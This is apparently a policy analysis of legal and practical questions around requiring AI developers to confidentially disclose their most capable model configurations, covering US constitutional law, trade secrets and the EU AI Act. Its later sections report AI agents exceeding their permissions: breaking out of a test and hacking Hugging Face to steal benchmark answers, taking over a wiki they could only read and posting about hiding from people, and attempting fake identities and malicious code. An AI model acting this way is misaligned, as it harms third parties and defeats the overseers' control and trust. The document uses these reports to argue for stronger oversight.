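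Keeping reports confidential doesn't by itself protect a reporting law from strict scrutiny. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied that standard to a California law that made online businesses report to the state on whether their services might harm children. The court later explained that the problem was the requirement to give subjective opinions on a politically contested issue.

The court drew a similar line in a preliminary ruling in November 2026 on California's climate disclosure laws. According to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that the state probably cannot constitutionally require them to report emissions by their suppliers and customers or to publish judgments about future climate risks.

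By this reasoning, Heron's developer would have trouble challenging a duty to report its model version, budget and score, because these are facts about its own work. It would have a better case against a duty to state whether Heron's risks are acceptable. A duty to pass on an outsider's unconfirmed result might resemble the rule on suppliers' emissions. If the law instead required the developer to repeat the test, the developer would be reporting a fact about its own model.

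The legal question is harder for internal models. The court treated Oregon's reports as commercial speech partly because they concerned drugs on the market. Heron's research agent isn't for sale, so a court might have to decide what standard applies to purely factual reports that aren't commercial speech. A confidential filing also can't inform customers or investors, so the government would have to rely on another interest, most obviously public safety. But filing confidentially would burden the company less than publishing, since it wouldn't have to say anything to the public.

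Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), is testing these limits by challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The trial judge refused to block the law. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges at the appeal hearing on 18 November seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the rulings on drug prices and climate.

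The Supreme Court may change the rules nationwide, because drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon case and in June it invited the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, cites an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70–75% of cases in which it invites those views. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, compares the law's effect to corporate espionage because it makes a business explain its pricing to competitors. That objection is much weaker against a confidential filing, although Morgan also objects to the government prying into private matters. Until the Supreme Court rules, appeals courts covering New York and Illinois don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

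### Who owns a secret after the government has it?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to the EPA disclosing its pesticide data and using the data to assess rivals' applications. The data had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million to develop. The U.S. Supreme Court held that whether the EPA's actions were a taking depended on the legal guarantees in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

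| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Disclosure of safety data, with some exceptions | No |

If a law guaranteed that the regulator would keep Heron's scaffold secret and Congress later ordered its publication, the government might therefore have to compensate the developer. A new law should state from the start when officials may publish a filing, for example to warn people about an immediate danger.

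Publishing details of an internal model might still expose the government to a taking claim. The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted the conditions in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, but a company that uses Heron only for its own research gets no such permission. The Ninth Circuit also relied on the drug industry's long history of regulation, which gave manufacturers less reason to expect secrecy, and frontier AI has no comparable history. A taking claim would be much weaker if the agency kept the details confidential, because the secret would keep most of its commercial value.

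Companies may still label too much as secret. Drug manufacturers had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims under the Oregon law by December 2023, according to their trade association. The state hadn't published any of the information those claims covered. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that the trial judge in the xAI case accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that the company hadn't shown its own data to be unusually sensitive. A regulator could likewise require a reason for each claim, so the developer couldn't mark all of Heron's page as secret just because one row described its scaffold.

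### Inspections and public records

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They don't need evidence of a crime to get one, because a neutral plan for choosing sites can be enough. Choosing Heron's pages at random would fit that approach well.

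"Closely regulated" industries have less Fourth Amendment protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest records without first giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI is closely regulated. A disclosure law would be legally safer if it let developers challenge a demand for test logs before facing a penalty, and provided a separate warrant procedure for emergencies in which they might delete records.

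Even a confidential filing can become public through a records request, but the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least when a company keeps the information private and the government has assured the company that it will do the same. The Court left open whether that assurance is necessary.

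Congress could remove most of that doubt by specifically exempting configuration filings, because the Act recognises exemptions in other laws. States have their own records laws, and California's SB 53 already exempts summaries of internal risk. The exemption should also cover copies that a state shares with other agencies.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only information strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. But the article doesn't let a developer refuse a valid request simply because the answer is secret.

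Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, discuss a procedure from a 2025 EU court case about automated credit scoring. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it gives the disputed information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The same approach would suit a configuration filing. Heron's developer would give the regulator everything, and the regulator would decide whether the public needed a short warning.

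The European Commission can share a developer's secrets in some cases. If it takes action against one developer, that company's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full case file, which may include another developer's secrets. They must keep the documents confidential, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. It can also disclose confidential information when there is an overriding interest, but must first give the owner a week to object. If a company fails to explain a secrecy claim when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

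The five-year time limit on fines may conflict with Article 78's duty to delete information that is no longer needed. An old test log could be the only proof that a developer hid a stronger configuration, so the Commission will have to decide how long it still "needs" such logs after it finishes checking a filing.

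## Should disclosure be required?

A narrow, confidential duty to disclose seems worthwhile, because developers' strongest systems can now do damage before they go on sale and regulators have no reliable way to learn about them. The best evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company. But officials would have learned only part of what they needed to know about that incident from a filing.

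The argument for the duty has three premises:

1. Developers have stronger systems than the ones regulators see.
2. The difference matters for serious risks, such as large cyberattacks.
3. Developers don't reliably share this information by choice.

If all three are true, regulators are judging serious risks on incomplete evidence, and asking politely won't fix that.

### Do developers have stronger systems than regulators see?

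Developers have stronger systems than the public sees. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios on 24 November, that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or, at times, impossible to control.

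These accounts are anonymous, and employees who take their worries to a journalist may not be typical. But in the replies these outlets quote, neither company disputed the gap. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Public results also show what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI produced proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems with help from another unreleased model.

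Regulators and government testers see more than the public does, though. The UK's AISI and America's CAISI test some models before release. Anthropic itself disclosed in its August risk report that staff were using a stronger, unreleased model heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called the model a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

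An official who read that report would have known that Model 2 existed, but not how much better it was at hacking. Anthropic was also less sure than usual, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements. A filing based on those tests would have been just as uninformative, so a disclosure requirement would work only if someone kept the tasks it names hard enough to detect improvements.

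The case for requiring disclosure is strongest in Europe. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

### Does the difference matter for serious risks?

In July, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, and the other was a research model that only the company could use. OpenAI said both models were running with "reduced cyber refusals" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*).

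The agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the exercises instead of solving them. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

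OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the research model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that had tested only Sol, with the safeguards customers get, would therefore have examined the model that contributed less to the attack, in a less capable configuration. The harm also came before OpenAI had to decide whether to release anything.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is more sceptical. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he calls the result "kind of an upper bound", because OpenAI had switched off filters that might have stopped the attack in its products. He is right that the incident reveals little about what an ordinary ChatGPT customer could do. But regulators need to know what happens near the upper bound, and in this case the model was running without the filters. Marcus also expects people to find ways through them.

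OpenAI has since acknowledged a similar difference in a product. When it announced the broad release of its Astra model in September, it said the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). There is no comparable incident for biological and chemical weapons, and the premise there rests more on caution than on evidence.

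If OpenAI had filed the research model's best hacking result in June, officials could have asked how the company was containing the model. But they would not have learned from the score that the agents were inclined to cheat. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. And if the agents had stolen the answers without anyone noticing, OpenAI's best recorded result on ExploitGym would have been partly fraudulent, even though the theft demonstrated real hacking skill.

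### Is voluntary sharing unreliable?

OpenAI eventually published a great deal about the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed in a post on 21 July that its models were responsible. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) notes that the post gave only a basic overview and didn't name the unreleased model. OpenAI's staff gave a fuller account at a security conference on 5 August, and the technical report followed on 26 August.

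That is far better than DuPont's record, but OpenAI decided what to reveal and when. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the think tank cep, credits the companies for their openness but calls it "a weak foundation for a security regime".

Accounts differ on when European officials found out. The Next Web reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two rapporteurs for the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had privately reported their incidents before they became public.

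Both statements could be true, since a confidential warning to the Commission might not reach a member of Parliament. The official's claim may also cover only a few days. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until Hugging Face published its post. If so, OpenAI could have warned the Commission only between 16 and 21 July, when the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it.

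After the private briefings, the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI was much slower to disclose another incident. In May or June, its agents took over DseWiki, a German programming website that they only had permission to read. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that they made more than 18,000 posts, some of them about escaping restrictions and hiding from people. OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks before it acknowledged the incident in September, after outside researchers had found it. The company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That excuse is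 reasonable, but the lack of a standard is a reason to write one into law.

Voluntary sharing therefore does work, but the information arrives late and incomplete, and on the company's terms. A legal duty to disclose would improve on that, although OpenAI could not have reported a breach it didn't know about.

### Would officials do anything with the information?

The argument also assumes that officials would act differently if they knew, a premise its supporters tend to leave out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation in June and wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. His point supports legal duties, but it also implies that disclosure would achieve little if nobody acted on it.

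The European Commission can act on a worrying filing. American officials have fewer settled powers, but they do intervene, and in June they issued an order against Anthropic's Fable 5. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, another company prompted the order by finding a way around the model's safeguards and telling administration officials who hadn't taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, yet the government issued no such order against it.

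With comparable filings for both models, officials could have checked whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. They might have ignored the answer, but a decision to treat the two models differently would have been harder to defend.

### Theft, leaks and competition

In its March 2025 response to a White House consultation on AI policy, Google urged the government to oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. These are the main security and competition objections to disclosure, and each deserves consideration.

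A regulator's archive would be an attractive target because it would describe every large developer's most capable configurations in one place. It would have to withstand AI agents as well as human spies, since OpenAI's agents got into OpenAI's own network. However, a thief who stole only the filings would still lack the model weights.

The regulator could reduce this danger by storing less information. Officials need the score, the budget and the search effort on file, but they could read the scaffold's design on the developer's premises and keep only a hash of it to confirm later that the design hadn't changed. This slows verification, which seems justified for the strongest hacking configurations but unnecessary for a coding benchmark.

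Disclosed information could leak to rivals, a concern Anthropic gave as a reason for redacting METR's study. Confidential filing would address most of this concern, although officials sometimes leave for jobs at the companies they oversee. A law could bar them from working on a competitor's models for a year or two.

Rivals could also speed up just because they learn that someone is ahead. That effect is probably small now, because the press already reports on unreleased models and companies announce their own mathematical results. Disclosure to foreign regulators is a harder problem, because most of the developers subject to the AI Act are American, and the US government may object if they have to send EU regulators a description of their most effective hacking agent.

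### The burden on developers

Companies also object that such rules are vague and slow them down. When Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Some investors, however, see uncertainty as a reason to have rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build "when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

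A requirement only to disclose wouldn't delay a release or stop a company from giving a new model to hospitals or software maintainers so they could fix security flaws before criminals found them. It could still take skilled people away from that work, because the engineers who know how to get the best hacking results out of Heron are probably the same ones who help defenders.

The financial burden depends on the size of the company. The $18 million a year for Heron's quarterly searches would be trivial for its developer, but it would add 18% to the training costs of a company that spends $100 million a year on training, the lowest level ARI's blueprint would cover. Smaller developers could search fewer tasks, starting with hacking.

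### Too few officials to use the filings

Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources didn't match its tasks. The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. In the United States, Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million. Money alone may not be enough, because hiring is difficult, according to a White House official quoted in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026).

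Offices of this size could handle reading the filings. Ten developers sending fifteen pages a quarter would produce 600 pages a year, or about 17 for each member of the European unit. Checking the filings would be more expensive. Repeating one round of ten developers' searches would cost $45 million, three times CAISI's entire budget.

A shortage of staff at regulators is a good reason to check a sample and to increase budgets, but it is a weak reason to leave the information with the companies, because an understaffed regulator gains more than a large one from knowing where to look.

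### False assurance

A filed maximum could make people feel safer than they should. If Heron's page gives a success rate of 42%, a minister may assume Heron can do no better, although Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish such a limit. Developers could also tune their results. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned Axios that companies might try to "game" the benchmarks that determine how the government regulates them.

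Labelling the figure as a lower bound would help, as would the filing's row on search effort. The law should also state that receiving a filing does not mean approving the model. Otherwise a developer whose agent caused a disaster could argue that officials had known what the agent could do and hadn't objected.

The objection with the least satisfactory reply is that officials may trust an official number more than it deserves. They already judge a model by its public version, which is usually a worse guide than the filing would be, but they know that judgment is rough.

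### What would the alternatives catch?

Disclosure has several rivals, and each would reveal something that the others tend to miss.

| Approach | What it is best at catching | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the strongest known configuration | A powerful set-up that nobody has sold or misused yet | Anything the developer doesn't know |
| Direct government testing | Abilities and behaviour the developer hasn't looked for | Systems that officials don't know about or can't reach |
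| Mandatory vetting before release | An unsafe product that its developer wants to sell | Models that stay inside the company |
| Regulation of the company | Weak security, ignored warnings and bad incentives | How good a particular model is at a particular task |
| Incident reporting | Harm that nobody predicted | Dangerous abilities that haven't yet caused an incident |
| Voluntary agreements | Information that no law covers yet | Whatever the company prefers to keep back |

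AISI's work illustrates the advantage of testing models directly. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores alone would not have revealed these actions. After the DseWiki incident, Benifei called for the AI Office to get access to models and evaluate them itself "rather than rely on corporate self-reporting". But officials can only test models they can access, and nobody outside OpenAI had access to its research model.

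Vetting is the only approach on the list that requires someone to decide whether a product is safe enough before the public gets it. Sexton wants vetting to be mandatory and models that fail it to be kept off the market. He admits that agencies can take years over decisions that AI developers make in months, and that a president could abuse the power to block a model. Vetting at release also wouldn't have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI wasn't releasing it.

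The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would use government-licensed private auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model even during development. The bill is therefore more intrusive for a company than ordinary vetting. However, the developers would pay the auditors, and Sexton points out that nobody would have to judge each model before its release.

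Company regulation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, fits the Hugging Face incident well. About a month before 27 June, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's network. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity, and the staff on duty decided to let the test continue. The attack came about two weeks later. An inspector who examined how OpenAI handled alerts might have found the weakness without knowing the research model's scores.

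Incident reporting would have alerted officials to the attack, but only afterwards, and lawyers dispute whether EU law required a report. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But a Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that Sol, at least, was on sale in Europe, so OpenAI already had to secure it and report serious incidents. Küsters suggests copying aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

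Voluntary agreements are quicker to change than laws and can cover subjects that legislators haven't defined. OpenAI argued for a voluntary partnership with the federal government in its response to the 2025 White House consultation. Such agreements can achieve a lot when a company cooperates, as AISI's access to models with their filters off shows. Sexton objects that a company can withdraw at any time.

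If a government could afford only one of these approaches, direct testing would probably be the best choice, because officials would learn both what a model does and what the company believes it can do. Disclosure is much cheaper, and it would make testing more useful. If officials had known from a filing that OpenAI's research model was better at hacking than Sol, they could have asked to test the research model.
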